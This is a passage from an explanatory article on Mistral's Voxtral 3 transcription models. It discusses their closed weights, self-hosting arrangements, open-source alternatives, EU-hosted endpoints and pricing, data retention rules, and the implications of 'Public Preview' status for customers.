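Version 3 has no open model, and version 2 had only one. In February, Mistral released the weights of the live model but offered the recording model through the API, according to Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 2*. Realtime 3 therefore replaces an open model with a closed one, while the new Mini replaces a model that was already closed. For finished recordings, the newest Voxtral models that anyone can download are the chat models of 2025.

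Mistral has given little sign that it plans to change this soon. In the summary of its December post, it describes the normalizer as open source but does not mention releasing the models. In its *Changelog*, it promises open weights "coming soon" for Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model it launched two weeks before Voxtral 3, but the entry for Voxtral 3 has no such promise.

The text models behind Small and Mini are open, but they can't process speech. Someone would have to add an audio encoder and train the combined model on many transcribed recordings, which is most of the work that went into Voxtral.

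Mistral does not appear to have explained why it kept the weights closed. One plausible reason is competition from companies that host open models. OpenRouter's *Mistral: Voxtral Mini 3B 2507* shows that DeepInfra, one such company, charges $0.000017 a second, or about $0.001 a minute, for transcription with the open Voxtral Mini of 2025. That is about a third of what Mistral charges for Transcribe 2. If Mistral released Small's weights under Apache 2.0, other hosts could undercut its price within days.

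Critics object mainly because open models are a large part of Mistral's reputation. GYIBB calls the closed weights a break from it. Two months earlier, Mistral had argued in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that open weights let customers see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. It called all three necessary for critical work, and named Voxtral among its specialist models in the same section.

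The complaint is fair as far as inspection and independence go. A hospital that downloaded the February model can retrain it on local accents and keep using it even if Mistral goes out of business, but customers who use Small through the API can't do either.

### Can customers run it themselves?

Mistral said in October that Voxtral 3 was available immediately for "self-deployment on your own infrastructure". Cornelißen reports that Mistral arranges this through its sales team, and TrustList describes it as running the models on-premises or in a private cloud "by arrangement with Mistral". A bank can therefore negotiate a contract and run Small in its own data center. Six days after Mistral's statement, Bartlett (2026) reported in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that there was nothing to download, so a hobbyist or a small software company can in practice use only the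 API.

Mistral said in August that most of its customers run its models in their own data centers and cloud environments. In February, it offered private installations of both version 2 models, including the closed one.

Mistral says in its pricing FAQ that anyone can host its models anywhere but that commercial deployments need a Mistral license. This is probably accurate for Voxtral 3, which has no public license, but it can't be right for models under Apache 2.0, which already permits commercial use. The cost and terms for Voxtral 3 would then depend on the contract, so customers should ask how long they may keep using the model, whether they may fine-tune it and whether they will receive updates.

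The two offline models need very different hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Mini's 4 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. Small's 119 billion would take up about 238 gigabytes, so it would need several data center cards. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce that to about 60 gigabytes, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

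Mistral charges $240 to transcribe 1,000 hours of audio, so few organizations would run the model privately to save money. The main reason to do so is to keep recordings away from Mistral's servers.

### Open alternatives

Anyone who wants to run a recognizer without a contract has several options. Bartlett recommends two recent models, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC:

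| Model | Languages | License | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 30, plus 22 Chinese dialects | Apache 2.0 | 4.7 GB |
| Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC | 7: English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Japanese | Apache 2.0 | Under 1 GB |
| Voxtral Realtime (February) | 13 | Apache 2.0 | About 9 GB |
| Voxtral Small (2025) | 9 by Mistral's December count, 8 on the model's own page | Apache 2.0 | About 48 GB |

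The figures for Qwen and Granite come from the models' own pages, not from Bartlett's tests. The two Voxtral sizes are estimates that again assume two bytes per parameter. IBM also publishes a version of Granite marked "NC", which covers only English and doesn't allow commercial use.

None of these models comes close to the 53 languages that Mistral lists for Small and Mini. Qwen3-ASR covers the most of the four, with 30. Whisper covers more languages and is also free to run, but it was by far the least accurate model in Mistral's multilingual test. Granite may be enough for a company that needs only German and French, and it is small enough to run on an ordinary office computer. A company with callers who speak Kannada or Icelandic has a much stronger reason to pay for Voxtral.

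### What does "EU-hosted" guarantee?

Mistral advertises an "EU-hosted API", but using it doesn't automatically keep recordings in Europe. The company has three web addresses for its API, which it calls endpoints. Mistral's *Regional inference* guide explains that the default one, `api.mistral.ai`, has no fixed location. Mistral makes no commitment about where it processes audio that customers send there. To have the model run in Europe, a developer must use `api.eu.mistral.ai` instead. (The third address is for the United States.)

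The European endpoint's data centers are in EU and EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), so processing isn't limited to the EU. This makes little difference under data protection law, because the EU's rules apply in the first three EFTA countries and the European Commission recognizes Switzerland's as adequate. But a public body whose contract requires processing inside the EU should ask Mistral which countries are involved.

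The guarantee covers where the model runs, but account settings, API keys, billing, usage statistics and other operational data may still be handled elsewhere. In its August post, Mistral also allowed for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the chosen region, and referred customers to its Trust Center for details.

The regional endpoints lack some features, including batch processing and storage for uploaded files, so a customer can't combine European processing with the batch discount. Available models also vary by region. According to TrustList, Voxtral 3 is available on the European, US and global endpoints. Developers can check European availability by requesting the list of models from the European endpoint.

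#### Does the surcharge apply to audio?

Mistral charges 1.1 times the list price on regional endpoints. It defines the surcharge in terms of tokens and cached text and doesn't mention minutes of audio, so it is unclear whether transcription costs more in Europe.

OpenRouter's prices for the previous Mini hint that the surcharge does apply. It lists one price of $0.000050 a second, which matches Mistral's standard $0.003 a minute, and another of $0.000055, exactly 1.1 times as much. The higher price could well be for a regional endpoint, though it could also be another host's 10% markup. If the surcharge applies, 1,000 hours would cost $264 with Small and $528 with Realtime 3, an increase that is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

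### How long does Mistral keep recordings?

A recording processed in Paris can still remain on a server there after processing. Mistral normally keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days to monitor abuse, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025).

That policy doesn't apply to businesses that process personal data as part of their work, which will be most Voxtral customers. These customers are legally responsible for the data, and Mistral processes it on their behalf. Cornelißen notes that Mistral's terms of service include a data processing addendum for this purpose. Thirty days is a reasonable assumption for business customers too, but it is worth confirming in the addendum.

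Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral keeps audio and transcripts only as long as it needs to produce the result. According to Mistral's help center page *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?*, customers have to explain why they need it, and Mistral approves or denies requests at its discretion. Approval appears in the account's privacy settings.

A more serious obstacle for Voxtral 3 is that Mistral's *Zero data retention* guide includes the transcription endpoint but excludes all models in Public Preview. As long as Voxtral 3 has that status, even approved customers aren't covered when they use it. Cornelißen's article mentions that the endpoint is included but not that preview models are excluded, so it could easily mislead readers. Mistral's October announcement could too, because it promises control over "whether any audio is retained". At present, that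 promise seems to hold only for customers who run the models themselves.

A clinic that wants to transcribe consultations with Small can use the European endpoint, but it should expect Mistral to keep the recordings for about a month. If that is unacceptable, the clinic can negotiate a private installation, use an open model or wait for the preview to end. It could also apply for zero retention with Transcribe 2, which appears to be eligible. But Transcribe 2 supports 40 fewer languages and makes many more errors in labelled conversations, and Mistral advises against starting new projects with it.

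Zero retention doesn't cover files for batch processing or files stored through Mistral's upload service, even with models that are out of preview. Separately, Mistral says it doesn't train its models on data from the paid version of its API, but it may use data from free accounts unless the user opts out. Someone trying Voxtral on a free account should therefore avoid uploading real patient calls.

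### What "Public Preview" means for a customer

Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* describes preview models as nearly final. They cost as much as finished ones, but customers get weaker guarantees:

| | Public Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Can Mistral change the model without notice? | Yes | No |
| Notice before retirement | 1 month | 6 months |
| Is Mistral committed to a finished release? | No | Already released |
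| Is zero data retention possible? | No | Yes, on request |

The first row matters most for accuracy. During the preview, Mistral can replace the model behind the name `voxtral-small-transcribe-3-0`, even though the name includes a version number. An update could improve average accuracy but make transcripts worse in one language, or change how the model writes dates and break a program that reads them. Cornelißen suggests keeping 10 to 20 typical recordings with hand-corrected transcripts. Running the recordings through Small again every week or two would reveal most such changes and cost 24 cents per hour of audio.

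According to Cornelißen, Small could only transcribe speech at launch, but Mistral has announced that it will also translate speech, summarize it and answer questions about it.

Mistral deprecated the previous Mini, a finished product, on 31 October and advises customers to switch to the new Mini, which is a preview. Mistral's policy allows this. It also gives finished models six months' notice, which would keep the older Mini running until about the end of April 2027 if the notice period began with the deprecation.

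Relying on the full notice period may be unwise. The *Changelog* for 29 September lists OCR 4.0, a document-reading model from June, as deprecated and retiring the next day. Mistral may have warned customers earlier elsewhere, and it had offered a replacement since July. Still, a company whose product depends on one of these models should have an alternative ready.

Voxtral 3 was still in preview in mid-November, when the *Changelog* showed no change since the launch. Mistral hasn't announced a date for general availability. The replacement for OCR 4.0 became generally available about six and a half weeks after its release, and the same schedule would put Voxtral 3 in early December. Customers waiting for zero data retention can check the model's status in Mistral's documentation before they send sensitive recordings.
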